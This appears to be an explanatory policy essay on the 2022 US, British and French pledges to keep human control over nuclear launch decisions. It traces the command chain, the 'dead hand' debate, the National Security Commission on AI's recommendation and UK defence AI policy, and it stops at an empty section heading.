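# The 2022 US, British and French statements on human control of nuclear weapons use

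## How the three states decide on nuclear use

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France stated that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain said this in June in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The three governments said it jointly in a paper dated 29 July, written for that August's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States made its own statement in October in its Nuclear Posture Review. The Arms Control Association collects the statements in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). They differ in how much of the process leading to a launch they cover.

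None of the three texts is a treaty. A US treaty needs the Senate's advice and consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). A government can issue or rewrite a strategy, a conference paper or a policy review without any such vote. Promises of this kind are closest to what officials call risk reduction, meaning measures intended to make nuclear use by accident, error or escalation less likely without reducing arsenals. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes these measures as less formal than arms control.

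### The treaty and the posture review

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a nuclear-weapon state is a country that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Article VI obliges them to pursue disarmament. *Nuclear weapons profile* (Mills, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing on France, discusses this duty alongside President Macron's decision to enlarge the French arsenal. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) counts nine countries with nuclear weapons, the other four being India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

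Parties to the NPT normally meet every five years in a Review Conference, where they assess the treaty and try to agree on a final document. Before and during the conference, any party or group of parties can submit a working paper with its views and proposals. The conference need not adopt the paper or even discuss it at length, so it represents only the views of the governments that submitted it.

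A Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) is the public document in which a US administration sets out its nuclear policy and forces. Recent ones date from 2010, 2018 and 2022. An NPR includes declaratory policy, which is what the government says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. The president issues the classified guidance that military planners use in a separate document.

### Who can give the order

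Officials call the use of a nuclear weapon in war "employment". In all three states, one political leader alone can order it, an arrangement known as sole authority.

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to NSC-30, a National Security Council paper of 1948, and finds that the Defense Department reaffirmed it as recently as 2024. Lewis and Tertrais call the rule a matter of tradition more than of right, while the Congressional Research Service derives it from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Either way, the president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects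 doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, has said that the order can bypass the secretary, who could not stop it anyway.

Presidents have at times given commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Standing orders code-named Furtherance, in force from 1957 to 1968, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The documents called this response "automatic", meaning that commanders had standing instructions, not that a machine would fire by itself. Lyndon Johnson had the orders revised in October 1968, after every adviser at the meeting recommended it. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal grant of advance authority seems to have ended in 1992.

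Britain's prime minister holds the same sole authority. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told the Commons in February 2026 that this applies even when British weapons form part of a NATO response (Hansard, *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026). *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), by a retired rear admiral who once oversaw British nuclear policy, is the fullest public account of the system. A small group of ministers and officials advises the prime minister, and the armed forces have no formal say in whether to launch. In a crisis the prime minister can name nuclear deputies, who take over the decision if the prime minister dies.

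Britain's letters of last resort are for use if an attack has killed everyone who can authorise nuclear use and has wrecked communications. Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes a letter to the commanding officer of every missile submarine, with orders for that event. Only the prime minister knows what the letters contain. A captain who suspects that such an attack has happened must work through a long series of checks before opening the letter. The orders are a human decision, but the prime minister may have made it years earlier, with no knowledge of the war in question.

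The letters are also why British submarines have no locks on their weapons, whereas American missile crews need codes from outside to unlock theirs. Gower infers from the last-resort policy that a British submarine sails with everything it needs to fire. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to launch from the physical ability to do so. The two are unusually separate in Britain, where one person in London may order a launch but a crew at sea could carry one out without that order.

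In France, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Macron insisted in March 2026 that this would not change, even as he offered European allies a larger part in French nuclear exercises.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack, inform the leader and carry a launch order to the forces. The American version comprises about 250 separate systems, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3. NC3's designers must meet two competing demands, that the weapons always fire when the leader orders it and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma.

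The steps below follow Knight-Boyle's account of an American response to incoming missiles, with British details from Gower.

1. Detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines almost as soon as a missile leaves the ground. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can spot an intercontinental missile in flight about ten minutes after launch.
2. Assessment. Ground stations process the satellite data and send it to three command centres: the joint US-Canadian warning command NORAD, US Strategic Command (the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces) and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. A warning system compares sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Duty teams then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real.
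3. Informing the leader. Officers call progressively more senior people into a conference and, if the warning holds up, bring in the president over a secure line. In a massive surprise attack they would probably go to the president at once.
4. Presenting options. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the strike plans in the "black book", which a military aide carries in the briefcase known as the football. Planners can draw up a small new strike during a crisis, but not one with hundreds of weapons.
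5. Authorisation. The president chooses a plan, or chooses to wait, and proves his identity to the command centre with a code from a card called the biscuit. In Britain the prime minister authenticates a firing message that officials have drafted on the basis of his or her decision.
6. Transmission of the order. The Pentagon centre can turn the president's choice into a coded message of about 150 characters and send it within a minute. In Britain two operators handle the message together at every stage, and it travels to the submarine by several routes, at least one of which can survive a nuclear attack on the country.
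7. Execution by crews. American land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. On a British submarine two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate and decode the message before the boat moves into position to fire.

The United States has the least time for this sequence because it keeps the option of launch under attack, which means firing after it detects an incoming strike but before that strike lands. A missile from Russia takes around thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast takes perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the other steps would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. Britain does not face this time limit. One of its four missile submarines is always at sea and very hard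 to find, and in peacetime its missiles have no targets loaded and need several days' notice to fire.

A president or prime minister could also decide to use nuclear weapons first, without any warning of an attack. The order would then start with the leader, and the first three steps would be skipped or reduced to ordinary intelligence reporting. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that such an order would be questioned, since no incoming missile would limit the time to respond. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said that he would have wanted to know why the president was asking about nuclear weapons at all.

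It is harder to say how much of a check the crews who receive a launch order provide. Five two-person crews control each squadron of fifty American land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. On submarines, individual judgement may count for more. In a reply published with Gower's essay, the former submarine officer Robert Forsyth recalled that on Polaris patrols he and a fellow officer had privately agreed not to fire without positive indications that Britain was under attack. In his answer, Gower called this insubordination. Forsyth believed that a captain is responsible for the legality of a strike and cannot simply authenticate the order and obey it.

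### Where machines already work, and where AI could enter

This chain has long been automated. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, describes computers in use throughout the nuclear enterprise, most of them running conventional programs that people wrote line by line. They process the satellite data, help compare it with radar tracks, encrypt and carry messages, and handle everything after launch. A Trident missile, the type that British submarines carry, checks its position against the stars, steers itself and releases its warheads, and nobody can redirect or destroy it in flight.

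In machine learning, the kind of AI behind current systems, the program instead derives its rules from data, and people can rarely follow how it reached a given result. It is most likely to be used in the steps before authorisation, where it could merge sensor readings into a judgement about whether an attack is under way (step 2) or generate courses of action for commanders (step 4). It could also help with work done long before a crisis, such as planning a cruise missile's flight path or predicting which parts will fail. It is not publicly known which of these uses any particular state has adopted. The same article reports no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision.

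A mistake in assessment would have the furthest-reaching effects. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI in charge of merging the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic exercise tape supplies the same readings as a real attack. The argument assumes a system that receives only the sensor data, but it does show that the people in the warning centres helped that night because they could look for evidence elsewhere.

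AI can also influence the leader from outside NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries most about neighbouring systems: intelligence sensors, conventional weapons networks, and language models that help to write assessments. Their output could shape what a president believes without anyone in the conference knowing that AI had contributed. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state meant to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. But he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, telling senators that year that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Both can be true only if supporting a decision is separate from the decision procedure, and the two are hard to separate when a leader has ten minutes to decide.

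### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control come from the debate on autonomous weapons. A human is in the loop when a system cannot take a given action until a person has authorised it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when no person is in a position to approve or stop what the system does.

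These phrases are often credited to the US Defense Department, whose 2012 directive on the subject was still in force when the three governments made their promises. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) has no entry for "the loop", however. It defines three kinds of weapon, which Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons matches to the popular terms:

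| Term in the 2012 directive | What the weapon does | Popular term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets "that have been selected by a human operator" | In the loop |
| Human-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" | On the loop |
| Autonomous | Once activated, selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator" | Out of the loop |

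The directive treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons. The Department replaced the directive in January 2023 but changed the last definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

The definitions fit nuclear weapons imperfectly. They concern a weapon picking a target, whereas a nuclear launch follows a chain of separate judgements by different people. Human supervision also means little once a ballistic missile has been launched, because nobody can call it back, so a person on the loop would have to step in before launch. The directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find and identify possible targets, rank the ones its operator has selected and time the shot, provided that a person decides what to engage. By analogy, a president could be in the loop at step 5 even if software had done nearly everything in steps 1 to 4.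 *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds it unclear whether official promises to keep a human "in the loop" cover the assessment of early warning or only the decision to launch.

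## The proposal for a public pledge, 2018–2021

American leaders promised during the Cold War to keep a "human in the loop" for any nuclear launch (Hill and Gerras 2024). Advances in AI reopened the subject. In *STRATCOM's Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3*, a Breaking Defense interview that seems to date from spring 2018, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said he expected AI to "play an important part" in the next generation of NC3 but insisted that "there have to be humans in the loop". He said that nuclear operations leave no room for mistakes, so people must be "in place at critical points" to check. His published remarks don't specify which points he meant, and they were not binding. Over the next three years, outside experts and then a commission that Congress had set up urged the government to make a formal commitment.

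### An American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published in August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed automating nuclear retaliation. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time a president had to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States, but a RAND engineer they quoted thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy parts of the nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) before an order went out.

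"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" proposed four remedies for the short warning the United States would have of a nuclear attack. The country could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. It could place missiles near its rivals' borders, giving them equally little warning and therefore a reason to negotiate. Finally, it could build a nuclear command, control and communications system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces, without anyone having to authorise the launch at the time.

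The article was more hesitant than its title. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI had failed many times, and that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot learn nuclear war that way. They also wrote that their main concern was the loss of decision time, not any particular solution to it.

### Perimeter and Poseidon

"Dead hand" is the nickname of Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union introduced in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed its leaders. According to *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), three officers in a deep bunker were to launch small command rockets if the system found that the military hierarchy no longer existed and detected signs of a nuclear explosion. As these rockets flew across the country, they would trigger the launch of all remaining Soviet missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces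 said that Perimeter existed and was operational.

Accounts disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. An article in War on the Rocks describes it as passing launch authority to a lower-level official when it could not reach the leadership. A later piece by the dead hand's proponents mentions no such official and describes the loss of contact as leading directly to a launch. If the officers in the bunker had the final say, a human still made the decision, although not the head of state, and a promise that only humans will authorise nuclear use would not rule out such a system.

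Poseidon is a newer Russian weapon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range that is designed to explode off a coastal city or port. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, cite press reports on Perimeter and Poseidon in the same footnote, and both reports use the phrase "doomsday machine". A pledge about authorisation covers who orders a launch, which is the problem Perimeter raises, but it does not cover what an uncrewed weapon like Poseidon does on its own during a long voyage after someone has ordered it.

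### The replies

Some critics denied that decision time had shrunk much. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, pointed out that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more warning, even if its target is harder to predict. Poseidon, an underwater drone, could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in inland Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast had threatened Washington since the Cold War. O'Brien thought Russia had built the new weapons to get past American missile defences.

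Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country can tolerate some loss of warning time if it has a secure second strike, meaning forces that can retaliate after absorbing an attack. Lowther and McGiffin had anticipated this argument and objected that relying on a second strike meant accepting the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of the country's leaders. But an automated launch would not stop the incoming missiles either. Its advantage would be to deter the attack, or to fire weapons that the attack would otherwise destroy. The case for it therefore depends heavily on how much the United States needs to launch under attack, and missile submarines at sea reduce that need. Submarines do not solve the problem of a dead president, for which O'Brien suggested cheaper remedies: mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight,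 or letters of last resort like Britain's.

The critics also doubted that software could do the job. Horowitz noted that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so designers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated attacks. O'Brien added that a Go board is never ambiguous, whereas an enemy in a crisis would feed false data to American sensors and might then destroy them. He wanted AI only to help people decide.

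One of Horowitz's objections also applies to human control. It concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system reports. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they believed it anyway, and afterwards recalled supporting evidence that had never existed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of five incoming missiles to be false. Horowitz feared a future in which Petrov's successor "doesn't use his judgment", and keeping a person in the loop does not by itself prevent that.

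Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave the Pentagon's rejection at a conference in September 2019, saying that he had read the article and that his answer was "No. We do not." He wanted AI throughout the Defense Department, but nuclear command was the "one area where I pause", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). His centre had no part in modernising NC3, so he was describing his own view more than the plans of those who did. He also disliked the term "arms control" for AI and preferred to start with international rules and norms, an approach that fits well with a public pledge.

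In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics of an earlier article had attacked a straw man. He wrote that the article's title was meant to provoke and that AI was only one of four options. He also argued that people make mistakes under stress and in groups, and that nuclear safety has come from layers of protection, which an AI system would need too.

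Lowther and McGiffin renewed the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), which described a system with two settings. On manual, it would show the president the response closest to one he had chosen in peacetime. On automatic, it would match the attack to a chosen response and "authorize the execution of a response" itself. They argued that this gave AI no decision-making authority, because the president had made the choices beforehand. Yet the software would still decide whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled, the judgements that Petrov had to make.

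Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, thought the debate over a dead hand was distracting people from a more immediate issue. NC3 already used older kinds of AI, and they wanted to know where newer kinds would be added and at what risk. From public sources they identified 99 American NC3 systems. After interviewing experts, they judged that about 39 percent of these could plausibly use deep learning, the form of machine learning behind most recent advances. Applying that share to all of NC3 gave more than 93 systems, many of them for radio and signal processing. None of the designers they spoke to had said they intended to add deep learning. Still, the estimate shows how widely AI could be used in NC3 without any machine deciding to launch, and Reiner and Wehsener worried that errors might accumulate as one system passed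 its output to the next.

### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to find ways for the United States to keep its technological advantage. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, Chapter 4 of the Commission's final report of March 2021, rejects a global ban on autonomous weapons and endorses the Pentagon's procedures for fielding them safely.

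The chapter's first recommendation is nevertheless that the United States should state clearly and publicly that decisions to authorise nuclear employment "must only be made by humans" and never by AI or an autonomous system. The chapter proposes including this statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and a version of it appeared there in 2022. It also recommends that Washington press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to issue similar statements.

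The Commission presented this statement as an affirmation of existing policy, but it added to that policy. As evidence, the Commission quoted a 2020 Defense Department handbook, under which a decision to employ nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President". That sentence specifies who must authorise use but does not mention machines. A president who switched on Lowther and McGiffin's automatic setting could therefore claim to have given explicit authorisation in advance. That claim would be much harder to defend under the Commission's wording, because the system would be authorising the particular launch.

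NSCAI expected the statement to demonstrate that the United States used AI responsibly and to help keep AI systems from escalating a conflict. Rivals would have less reason to fear an AI-enabled "bolt-from-the-blue strike", and other countries might make the same pledge. The Commission was unsure whether Russia and China would. It cited a magazine article as evidence that Russia had once automated launch authorisation with its "dead hand", though Field's account of the three officers does not support so strong a description. Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their government would make an equivalent commitment. If neither country agreed, the Commission wanted a "strong international pressure campaign" to condemn them.

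Two footnotes narrow the recommendation. In one, the Commission accepts that AI "should assist" with early warning, launch detection and merging data from several sensors, which might eliminate false alarms. According to the argument about the 1979 training tape, an AI merging sensor data in this way might have accepted a false attack as real. The pledge would reserve the decision to launch for humans but allow AI to shape the information they base it on.

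The other footnote concedes that some leaders may want automation because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, a reason unrelated to foreign rivals. A leader who feared that officers would refuse, as Robert Forsyth had been prepared to do, might think this way. The Commission doubted that a political agreement could change such a leader's mind.

### Outside requests and the problem of checking

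Several groups had asked the Commission for something similar. In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence jointly submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*, which called for human oversight of AI with partial or full control over "highly destructive weapons, nuclear in particular". Oversight is a looser standard than authorisation, since it also covers a person who is only on the loop, able to intervene but not required to approve the system's actions. The three organisations also wanted more emergency lines between senior officials of rival countries.

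On 24 November 2020 the Arms Control Association arranged a meeting between arms control experts and representatives of the Commission. Klare's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021) reports that the experts asked for human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons and for talks with Russia and China about the dangers of automated command. They also proposed "tripwires", automatic blocks that would stop a command system from escalating without human approval. Klare, writing for the association, found all of these requests in the final report in some form. The nuclear recommendation had already appeared in nearly the same words in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) that January. The timing is consistent with influence from the November meeting, but Klare does not mention a request for a declaration in the Posture Review.

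The Commission admitted that nobody could verify the pledges. In the same chapter, it said that AI in weapons is hard to inspect because foreign inspectors would need access to the underlying code at short notice, and governments would not risk revealing it. It used this difficulty to argue against banning autonomous weapons, and added that Russian and Chinese commitments to such a ban "likely would be empty ones". The Commission never fully explained why their nuclear pledges would be worth more. One difference is that a ban would take away weapons that the Commission wanted the United States to have, whereas the United States did not intend to do what the nuclear pledge would forbid.

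Days after the report came out, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held a panel on it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the recommendation a "complete no brainer", though she said the question might be worth revisiting in ten to thirty years. She also wanted someone more senior than Shanahan to make the statement. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz compared an unverified pledge to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. He thought the lack of inspections might have made violations more likely but that the norm against biological weapons was still valuable. He expected an American pledge to put at least a little pressure on other countries. The moderator, Paul Scharre, disclosed that he and Horowitz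 had both been consultants to the Commission. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research argued that technical means of verification were years away and that governments should not wait for them.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

NSCAI argued that pledges could be stabilising even without verification because they would address "a classic prisoner's dilemma". If countries were confident that others were not building risky command systems, they would have less incentive to build their own.

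This reasoning fits an assurance game, not a true prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The table compares the two games for states A and B, each of which can keep humans in charge of launch decisions or automate them. The numbers are illustrative. A higher number is better for A, and B's position mirrors A's.

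| Choices | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both keep humans in charge | 3 | 4 |
| A automates, B keeps humans | 4 | 3 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 |
| A keeps humans, B automates | 1 | 1 |

Suppose A is certain that B will keep humans in charge. In the prisoner's dilemma, A still does better by automating, which yields 4 instead of 3. In the assurance game, A does better by keeping humans in charge too, because mutual restraint now yields 4.

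The same holds when A is unsure what B will do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B keeps humans in charge. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 1 + 2*p* from restraint and 2 + 2*p* from automating, so automating is better by one point whatever the value of *p*. In the assurance game, A expects 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from automating. Restraint is better once *p* exceeds one half, so greater confidence in B's restraint can change A's choice.

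Repeated play can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if each side can detect the other's defection and punish it later. Defection is hard to detect when nobody can verify the pledges, and a mistaken nuclear launch might leave no later round for punishment.

Even in an assurance game, a promise alone is not convincing. With these numbers, a state that secretly intends to automate gets 3 if its rival keeps humans in charge and only 2 if the rival automates, so it would make the same pledge as an honest state. A pledge can raise *p* only if something else supports it, such as the embarrassment of being caught or a known fear of accidents.

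Which game applies depends on whether a state would rather automate alone or have both sides refrain. The risk of an accidental launch favours mutual restraint, because it threatens the state that owns the system as well as its enemy. A secure second strike also favours restraint, because automation would add little to it. The opposing argument, which an article in War on the Rocks connects with the strategist Thomas Schelling, is that a more automatic response deters an enemy by leaving it less to gain from testing the other side's resolve. A government persuaded by this might want automation whatever its rivals did, and so might the leader in the Commission's footnote who distrusts his own officers.

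American behaviour may not match either column. The United States knew about Perimeter and did not copy it. It had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but according to Reiner and Wehsener it never built them into a dead hand, for fear of accidents. If American leaders believed that Moscow had automated its launches, they apparently still preferred human control. They would then keep humans in charge without a Russian or Chinese promise to do the same, and an American pledge would mainly reassure others.

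In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller asked all states with nuclear weapons to make public statements describing the role of human operators, setting limits on AI in nuclear systems, or both. They considered AI for communications and decision support relatively low in risk but wanted states to avoid automated retaliation altogether. They also went further than the Commission by recommending a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology was better understood and proven.

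## British and French positions up to the summer of 2022

Britain made the first of the 2022 promises in June, in a strategy for adopting AI across the armed forces rather than in a nuclear policy paper. In France, a decree gives the president authority over nuclear weapons. French ministers had refused to build weapons that act beyond human control, and officials rarely discussed AI and nuclear weapons together in public.

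### Section 5.3.1 of the Defence AI Strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is mostly about how to get more AI into the armed forces quickly. In the foreword Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, complained that people too often talk about AI as a threat. The ministry defined AI broadly, as a family of technologies that may let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data. The strategy mentions nuclear weapons under the last of its four objectives, which is to shape how AI develops around the world.

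Section 5.3.1, "AI, Strategic Systems and Deterrence", is about a page long and covers strategic stability, roughly a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first. The ministry thought that new weapons of mass destruction and "the integration of AI within strategic systems" might upset this balance. It also thought that new threats to communications and early-warning systems in space, and cyber threats to digital systems, had already made deterrence harder to calculate.

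The ministry said AI could make the problem worse "by encouraging machine-speed escalation", in which each side's systems respond to the other's before people can follow what is happening. It also suggested that more complex modelling and better-informed decisions might make leaders less likely to misjudge an opponent and escalate by mistake. It gave each possibility one sentence and did not say which it thought more likely.

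The promise comes at the end of a list of diplomatic aims. Britain would champion risk reduction, encourage talks among nuclear-armed states and between them and non-nuclear states, and study how AI affects cyber, space and nuclear matters together. The ministry then promised that, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It added, "We strongly encourage other nuclear states to make a similar commitment." The executive summary repeats the promise but leaves out this appeal.

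Under the clause about AI, Britain may put AI into its strategic systems, with no limit on where. The ministry promised to maintain human control of its nuclear weapons whatever it installs. This is easier to verify than a promise to keep AI out, because nobody has to settle whether a given program counts as AI to judge whether Britain has kept the promise.

"Political" is the most distinctive word. The American commission had asked for a statement that only humans would authorise nuclear use, which a general acting alone would satisfy. Political control rules that out, because in Britain it means control by the prime minister or a nuclear deputy. "Control", however, is vaguer than "authorise". Authorising a launch is a particular act at a particular time, but a leader might claim to control weapons through standing orders, a veto, or approval of the rules that a system follows. Britain's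 letters of last resort are already a very loose form of control, since the prime minister who wrote them may be dead when a submarine captain opens them.

On a natural reading, the appeal to "other nuclear states" also covers India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, not just the four other nuclear-weapon states under the NPT.

Section 5.3.1 specifies no test, review or responsible official for the promise. Elsewhere the ministry says that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", and that each part of the organisation should pursue the kinds of AI most relevant to it. That may be sensible for logistics software, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell who would object if a new tool in the nuclear chain started to weaken the prime minister's control.

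The ministry also seems to have both wanted and feared speed. It listed "machine-speed responses to threats" among the benefits of AI, a few dozen pages before its warning about machine-speed escalation. The nuclear promise only partly reconciles the two, because it keeps a person in charge of the nuclear decision but does nothing to slow the conventional fighting that might lead up to it. In a separate passage on building confidence between states, the ministry acknowledged that less human involvement in operations "could alter conflict thresholds and create spirals of violence and escalation". A prime minister in full control of Britain's nuclear weapons could still face a crisis that faster systems had started. The ministry proposed codes of conduct and talks with potential adversaries to address that danger, but had yet to develop them.

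Section 5.3.1 ends with a warning that if an adversary used AI to threaten or attack Britain, the government would consider both how the adversary had used it and the harm done when choosing its response. The ministry did not say what kinds of use would count against an attacker, or what the response might be.

### A looser rule for other weapons

The UK Ministry of Defence published a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), to accompany the strategy. The statement does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, but the ministry would also accept "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", which means that people decide beforehand what the weapon may do and then let it work.

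Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. The crew might need a defensive system that detects the missiles and opens fire faster than a human could react. People would have chosen to install the system, decided what it may treat as a threat and switched it on, but nobody would approve each shot. The ministry says that insisting on real-time supervision in this case could be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance".

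In an annex, the ministry states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The ship's defences do not contradict this, because the ministry reserves the term for weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement, and it counts setting the parameters as involvement. Under the American directive of 2012, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whoever set it up, so Britain could renounce "fully autonomous" weapons and still field one that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

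The same standard would be alarming if the ministry applied it to nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin's automated "dead hand" would easily meet it, because the president sets the parameters in peacetime and software carries them out. The words "at all times" in the nuclear promise suggest control that lasts until the moment of launch. But the ministry did not define "control" in section 5.3.1, and in the companion paper, published the same month, it used the word for arrangements in which no human watches the weapon fire.

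There are good reasons to treat a ship's missile defences differently from nuclear weapons. The ship's crew has only seconds to act, and the system is shooting at a missile. Britain's missile submarines don't face that time pressure, so Britain loses very little speed by keeping a person in charge of its nuclear weapons.

Unlike section 5.3.1, the companion paper addresses how AI might weaken a human decision without replacing it. The ministry adopted five ethical principles for all its uses of AI, from combat to administration. Under the principle of responsibility, it recognised that AI can blur human control through "the sorting and filtering of information presented to decision-makers". Another principle requires that people who rely on a system understand it well enough for their role, and that the ministry be able to audit either the system or its outputs. These requirements would be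 demanding for a program that merged warning data for a prime minister, but the ministry did not apply them to that case. It also said that the level of human control would vary with the context.

### Lovegrove in Washington

On 27 July 2022, two days before the date on the joint paper, Britain's national security adviser, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, gave a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS published the transcript as *The Future of Arms Control, Strategic Stability, and the Global Order* (2022).

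Lovegrove argued that strategic stability rests on deterrence and arms control, and that it was "at risk". Cold War planners had pictured escalation as a ladder that each side could watch the other climb. Lovegrove preferred the scholars Rebecca Hersman and Heather Williams's term "escalation wormholes", meaning sudden failures of deterrence that turn a crisis directly into strategic conflict. He blamed rapid technological change, hybrid warfare and competition in space and cyberspace, made worse by Russia's treaty violations and the growth of China's arsenal. He said that today's rivals had not come to understand each other's doctrine the way the Soviet Union and NATO had.

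Binding treaties remained the long-term aim, but Lovegrove saw "no immediate prospect of all the major powers coming together" to agree them. He wanted to start with risk reduction, and to regulate how states behave before trying to limit particular weapons. He also called for more countries and companies to join the discussion, for dialogue even without the prospect of agreement, and for stronger confidence-building measures. He praised, as one example, the American undertaking earlier that year not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That was a public promise about conduct, made by one government without waiting for a treaty, and the promise of human control over nuclear weapons is similar.

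Lovegrove did not mention that promise in his prepared remarks. According to the CSIS transcript, he cited the new Defence AI Strategy only for its plan to use AI in counter-proliferation and arms control, for example to check that states are complying. It is hard to conclude much from this, since the joint paper was about to appear and he may have had other priorities.

One of his remarks does bear on how far such a promise could be trusted. Before invading Ukraine, Russia had assured other governments that its troops on the border were there for an exercise. "We didn't believe it, and we were right not to do so," Lovegrove said. He hoped such reassurances would mean something again. Britain was asking other nuclear states, including Russia, for a reassurance that would be harder to check than a military build-up on a border.

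### What British officials left unsaid

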